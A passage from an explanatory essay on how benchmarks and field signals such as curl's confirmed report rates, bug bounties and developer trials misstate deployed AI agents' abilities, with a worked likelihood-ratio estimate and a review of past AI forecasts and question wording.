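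An agent's average score across such benchmarks can therefore be much higher than its success rate across the economy. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 40% of everything else. If 60% of benchmark tasks are programming, its average score is 70%. If programming is 5% of real work, its success rate across all work is 42.5%.

The trend can mislead in the same way. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, found faster improvement mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. In both fields, companies can check answers automatically and use the results to train models. An employer who wants to know how well AI does legal or managerial work should look for tests of that work, and acknowledge it if there are none.

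A benchmark score provides little evidence about whether agents are good or bad at the jobs the benchmark leaves out.

### Why high scores can go with small effects

Suppose the bank gives its programmers an agent with excellent scores, and a year later the department's output has risen by 5%. Benchmarks may have overstated what the agent can do. Or the agent may be very good, but the bank has been slow to use it. A simple formula shows why the total alone can't settle the matter:

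overall saving = share of work done with the agent × saving on that work

Programmers save 5% of their total working time if they use the agent for all their work and finish it 5% faster, or if they use it for a tenth of their work and halve the time that part takes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate ability. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index into estimated time horizons, then compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

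The size of that gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The earlier agent has a ten-hour horizon at 50% success and a two-hour horizon at 80%. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon drops from two hours to 24 minutes. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon drops to under four minutes, a 32-fold fall, though the agent is no less capable. In that case, its 50% horizon falls only from ten hours to just under six.

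Impossible tasks could produce a gap as large as Naam's, though there is no evidence here that they did. Naam's horizons are also extrapolations from other benchmarks, not METR measurements. A comparison at 50%, on tasks that a person had completed, would be much more convincing.

Epoch AI's own test supports Naam's conclusion more directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the organisation. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard it expects of employees. Slow adoption can't explain this, because Epoch AI gave the models the work. But Epoch AI is one employer with demanding research jobs, and a model that falls short of its standard may still save an employee time.

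The slow-adoption view is most closely associated with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set it out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that organisations need years to change their procedures, rules and staff training, so a technology's effects arrive long after the capability does. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that AI adoption lags behind gains in capability, and they recommend open-world evaluations partly because these give institutions time to prepare. Their own test illustrates why adoption can lag, because they accepted OpenClaw's known security risks and a bank might well refuse to.

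Kapoor partly agrees with Naam, since the CRUX group also thinks that benchmarks can overstate ability. The group cites earlier work in which agents' average accuracy improved drastically while their reliability improved much more slowly. An organisation may be slow to adopt an agent because the agent is unreliable, in which case both explanations are partly right.

Three observations would help to tell them apart.

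- Savings where use is already high. If people use an agent for nearly all suitable work and still gain little, slow adoption can't be the main reason. Choosing the jobs at random, as METR did, prevents people from trying the agent only on easy ones.
- Effects of an unchanged agent. If a company keeps the same model and harness for a year and the gains keep growing, its staff are learning or its procedures are catching up.
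- Results on identical work. If the agent does much worse on the bank's own faults than on a benchmark of similar faults, with the same budget, the benchmark score was too high as a guide to the bank's work.

The evidence supports different explanations in different places. The early-2025 trial suggests that scores overstate what agents can do, because its developers had the tools and used them. Anthropic is closer to full adoption, with agents writing most of its code. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That effect is large but far smaller than the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Most organisations use agents much less than Anthropic does, so slow adoption almost certainly hides some of what current agents could do for them. Scores probably still exaggerate how much these organisations would gain by adopting agents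 as fully.

### Where benchmarks are still the better instrument

Benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a ten-point gap may represent a small or an enormous difference in ability. The higher-scoring model is still usually the better one. Field results rarely show even which model is better, because agents get different jobs, users and budgets.

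Benchmarks are easier to repeat than field evidence. A researcher can run last year's model on this year's tasks and see how much has changed. A maintainer who has already reviewed a bug report can't review it again with fresh eyes, and a contest has only one set of opponents. Repeated runs also show how much of a difference in scores is due to luck, which a single app or bounty can't show.

Benchmarks also produce results much faster than field studies. METR launches about 1,000 runs for a new model and typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure its time horizon. The developer trial's results came out months after the developers did the work, when better tools were already on sale.

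These advantages become more expensive to keep as agents improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Benchmark developers may therefore time fewer people and rely more on guesses, as METR already had to do for its longest tasks.

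| Field | Time horizon | Developer trial | Merge review | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Capability on self-contained technical tasks | Effect of AI on skilled people's working time | Whether an agent's unaided code meets a project's standard | Upper-bound capability |
| Direction of bias | Level too high as a guide to messy work; trend too steep as a guide to work that is hard to check | Level of benefit too low, and trend too flat, when developers hold back the jobs that suit AI best | Level too low as a guide to what agents achieve with feedback; trend uncertain | Level too high as a guide to typical attempts; no clear trend, because tasks and helpers change |
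| Delay | Weeks, sometimes longer | Months | Months | Weeks to months |
| Ease of gaming | Moderately hard: some tasks are private, but companies can train on similar ones | Hard: METR assigns the jobs at random | Hard: reviewers don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the code | Cheap: try several times and publish the best run |

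## Combining the signals into an estimate and a forecast

No single field signal measures deployed capability well, but several together can support a good estimate if their flaws differ. The table groups signals roughly by what they track. The level and trend columns show which way each signal tends to be biased.

| Signal | What it tracks | Level | Trend | Delay | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
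| Confirmed rate at one project | Deployed capability of agents and their users | Unclear | Too flat | Days to weeks | Moderately hard |
| Confirmed rate of a bounty hunter | Deployed capability of an agent and its reviewers | Too high | Unclear | Weeks to months | Cheap |
| Merge rate of pull requests | Deployed capability of agents and submitters | Unclear | Unclear | Days to months | Moderately cheap |
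| Live Kaggle rank | Deployed capability of agents and the people directing them | Too high | Too flat | Weeks to months | Moderately cheap |
| Blind merge review | Quality of an agent's unaided code | Too low | Uncertain | Months | Hard |
| Remote Labor Index | Capability on self-contained projects | Depends on the work | Too steep | Weeks to months | Hard |
| Time horizon | Capability on self-contained technical tasks | Too high | Too steep | Weeks or longer | Moderately hard |
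| Past Kaggle contests | Capability on well-defined tasks | Too high | Too steep | Weeks to months | Cheap |
| Live programming finals | Upper-bound capability | Too high | Too flat or unclear | Days to weeks | Hard |
| Open-world evaluation | Upper-bound capability | Too high | None | Weeks to months | Cheap |
| Announcements of solved maths problems | Mostly upper-bound capability | Too high | Unclear | Days to months | Cheap to pick problems, hard to fake proofs |
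| Number of published flaws | Capability and adoption | Too low | Too steep | Weeks to months | Moderately cheap |
| Bounty ranking | Volume of accepted reports | Too high | Unclear | About three months | Cheap |
| Company usage data | Adoption and delegation | Too high | Unclear | One to two months | Cheap |
| AI's share of a company's code | Adoption | Too high | Too steep | Weeks to months | Cheap |
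| Token and web traffic | Adoption | Unusable | Too steep | Days to months | Cheap |
| Security agencies' warnings | Adoption by attackers | Rarely stated | Too flat | Two to three months | Moderately hard |
| AI companies' threat reports | Misuse of one company's models | Too low | Too flat | About two months | Cheap |
| Developer trial | Effect on working time | Too low | Too flat | Months | Hard |
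| Bounty payouts | Demand for scarce findings | Unclear | Too flat | Up to a year or more | Hard |
| Marketplace transactions | Economic effect and adoption | Unusable | Either way | Weeks to months | Cheap |
| Breach notifications | Effect of intrusions | Unusable | Too steep | Weeks or longer | Hard |
| Crime complaints | Effect of fraud | Too low | Too steep | 3 to 15 months | Hard to inflate, easy to mislabel |

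A rise is stronger evidence of improving capability when it comes from a signal that usually rises more slowly than capability does. If curl's confirmed rate and OpenRouter's token count both doubled, the change in curl's confirmed rate would deserve far more weight.

### Start with a claim that could be false

The claim "agents can find security flaws" is too vague to estimate, because one success anywhere would make it true. A better claim specifies who can use the agent, what it works on and how much help it gets, such as "publicly available agents find real flaws in well-audited code without expert help." A company planning to spend money based on such a claim should also specify a price per flaw and who counts as an expert.

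The next step is to look for signals that would probably look different if the claim were false. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method for finding questions whose answers could serve as such signals. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

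Many popular figures fail this test. For example, the number of writing jobs on Upwork would be about the same whether or not agents could find flaws in audited code, so it doesn't belong in this estimate.

### Likelihood ratios and a worked estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the signal if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false

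Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates the estimate. A ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, equal a probability of 20%, because probability = odds / (1 + odds).

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the claim about audited code is true, then learns that an agent has topped a bug bounty leaderboard. They think this had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is low because an agent can top a leaderboard by finding simple flaws in less carefully audited software, with staff checking its reports.

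They then learn that the confirmed rate at a well-audited project has recovered after a flood of bad reports. They put the chance of this at 60% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, a ratio of 6. The ratio isn't higher because some of the reporters may have been experts, or may have discarded the agent's mistakes.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
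| Leaderboard victory | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Recovered confirmed rate | 6 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Press release about the same findings, wrongly counted as new | 6 | 13.5 | 93% |

The last row shows how much double counting can distort the estimate. The right ratio for the press release depends on what the reader already knows. If the company would have announced those findings whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 69%. If the press release also includes logs showing that no expert stepped in, the logs are new evidence, and a ratio of 1.5 for them would raise the estimate to 77%.

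Two signals that come from the same attempts should count once. An analyst can find these overlaps by tracing each signal back to the attempts behind it and noting the agent, the dates and the people who submitted the results. HackerOne's figures on autonomous agents, for example, appear to consist mostly of XBOW's reports.

The 69% is also less precise than it looks. If the ratio for the confirmed rate were 3 instead of 6, the result would be 53%, and if it were 12, the result would be 82%. Starting from even odds would give 90%. Reporting this range and the assumption that matters most is better than reporting 69% alone.

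The absence of a signal needs its own likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 10% chance that police will publicly attribute a certain kind of break-in to an agent if agents can carry it out, and a 2% chance if agents can't. Such a report would multiply the odds that agents can do this by 5, but the absence of one would multiply them by 0.92 (0.90 / 0.98).

### Decide beforehand what would change the estimate

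People can explain away almost any result after they have seen it, so it helps to write down the ratios before the test. Suppose the bank gives a public agent to 20 programmers with no security training and asks them to search a well-audited program. The bank puts the chance of at least one confirmed flaw at 80% if the claim is true and 8% if it is false. Finding a flaw would raise the estimate from 69% to 96%, and finding none would lower it to 33%. If the bank's managers would not accept 33% after a failure, they should change their inputs before the test.

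Likelihood ratios work best for claims that are true or false. For a quantity, it is often easier to use each signal to set limits on the value. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI had doubled the speed of coding. Kokotajlo treated METR's second developer trial, which found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, as something like a lower bound because of its selection bias. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of four times, and another researcher's private estimate was 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole.

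Kokotajlo's approach is better than a simple average because it accounts for the direction of the trial's bias. But the private estimate is separate evidence only to the extent that it doesn't rely on the same trial and survey.

### Early signals and late ones

Contest wins and single demonstrations usually come early, because a company needs only one good run and can spend heavily on it. Confirmed rates and merge rates usually follow once ordinary users have the agent. Earnings and crime statistics tend to come late, because the totals change only after many people act differently.

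The gaps between these stages vary too much to assume a fixed delay. When a model won AtCoder's algorithm final, a comparable one was about to go on sale. But about 11 months passed between the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected and the misuse of a free hacking tool by people with little expertise. By October 2026, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath but had still had no large effect on GDP or employment (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

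In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland compares AI capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was forecasting the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, which was 0.27% in late 2024. Doubling it every year gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, though a single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, and Mayland suspected that experts had given too little weight to regulation and other practical obstacles.

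A forecaster can use the order of signals to estimate the chance that the next one will arrive in each quarter. Suppose an agent has completed a task in one expensive demonstration, and the forecaster wants to know whether ordinary users will be able to get an agent to do it within a year. The forecaster thinks the chance per quarter is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 40%. The chance within a year is then 34%, 59% or 87%, for an average of 60%.

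If two quarters pass and ordinary users still haven't managed it, the lower rates become more likely, and the chance that they will manage it in the following year falls to 54%. Assuming a fixed delay of six months would leave no sensible way to update.

Delays in publication need a separate allowance. The lack of FBI figures for autumn 2026, for example, says nothing yet about that autumn's crimes.

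Late signals can also move faster than forecasters expect. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

### How forecasts about the real world turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly close. For example, the forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for revenue and public opinion were much further off.

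Other forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and ran a tournament in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the tournament's early results.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
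| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI, which fits three of these four results. But forecasters overestimated public concern and also expected a higher SWE-bench Verified score than any model achieved. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would therefore be a poor correction.

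The revenue forecasts were also overconfident. Participants could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the 111 valid revenue ranges contained it. All 111 ranges were for the same outcome, though, so the misses reflect one surprise rather than many separate mistakes.

Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters have a much better record on AI's capabilities than on politics, the economy and culture. None of the four forecasts in the table covers how often deployed agents succeed, so the record gives little idea of how well people can forecast that.

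In the 2022 tournament, which asked 38 questions on AI, climate and other subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. A sensible forecast therefore starts from the trend and departs from it only for a stated reason, such as a change in the rules. It also uses the median of several people's forecasts, each made separately.

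### How wording decides the answer

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, but the forecast question will almost certainly still resolve as "no" for 2027.

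A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before deciding. Mayland noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. A forecaster who missed the rule but thought AI was bad at mathematics could score just as well on the 2027 question.

OpenAI has also said it will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Scientific American pointed out that OpenAI had solved the problem as written but not as many experts imagined it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, also requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Three reasonable-sounding questions about the same event could therefore resolve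 differently.

Some questions depend on a source that can change or disappear. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question had no answer. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, the survey's computer-use benchmark, changed midway through the year.

An old baseline can distort forecasts too. AI Digest told participants that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, but this used an August figure for OpenAI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had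 already published a result of 3.1 hours.

A loosely worded forecast can come true in too many ways. The State of AI Report (2026) counted its prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard" as correct because Kimi K3 led one ranking for web development. If there are 12 such rankings and a Chinese lab has an independent 5% chance of leading each, it has a 46% chance of leading at least one.

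A narrowly worded forecasting question can exclude an event that most readers would think relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a question on whether a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

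In the same survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $31 billion in 2026 if AI progressed rapidly, and $25 billion if it progressed slowly. The FBI's total will be a reliable measure of reported losses, but it won't be enough to show how much of them agents caused.

### A model question

A good forecast question about agents needs a source, a date, a denominator and a rule for attribution. Here is one based on curl:

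*Of the security reports that outsiders send to curl between 1 January and 31 March 2027 and that credit a publicly available agent, what share will the maintainers have confirmed as vulnerabilities by 30 June 2027?*

- Source: curl's public records on GitHub and HackerOne. If a report moves from one to the other, count it once and use the final verdict.
- Date: the day a report arrives decides whether it belongs in the count. Verdicts after 30 June do not count.
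- Denominator: every report that meets the attribution rule, including rejected and undecided ones. Leave out duplicates, and publish their number separately.
- Attribution: the reporter must name the model and harness, and state that the agent found the flaw without a person pointing it to the faulty code. Leave all other reports out of both counts.
- Cancellation: annul the question if fewer than 30 reports qualify, or if curl stops publishing the reports it rejects.

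The attribution rule relies on reporters' honesty, which a judge could check by asking a random sample of them for logs. Curl confirmed 15 or 16% of all reports in April 2026. A forecaster might start from that rate, then go lower because the maintainers have since become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.
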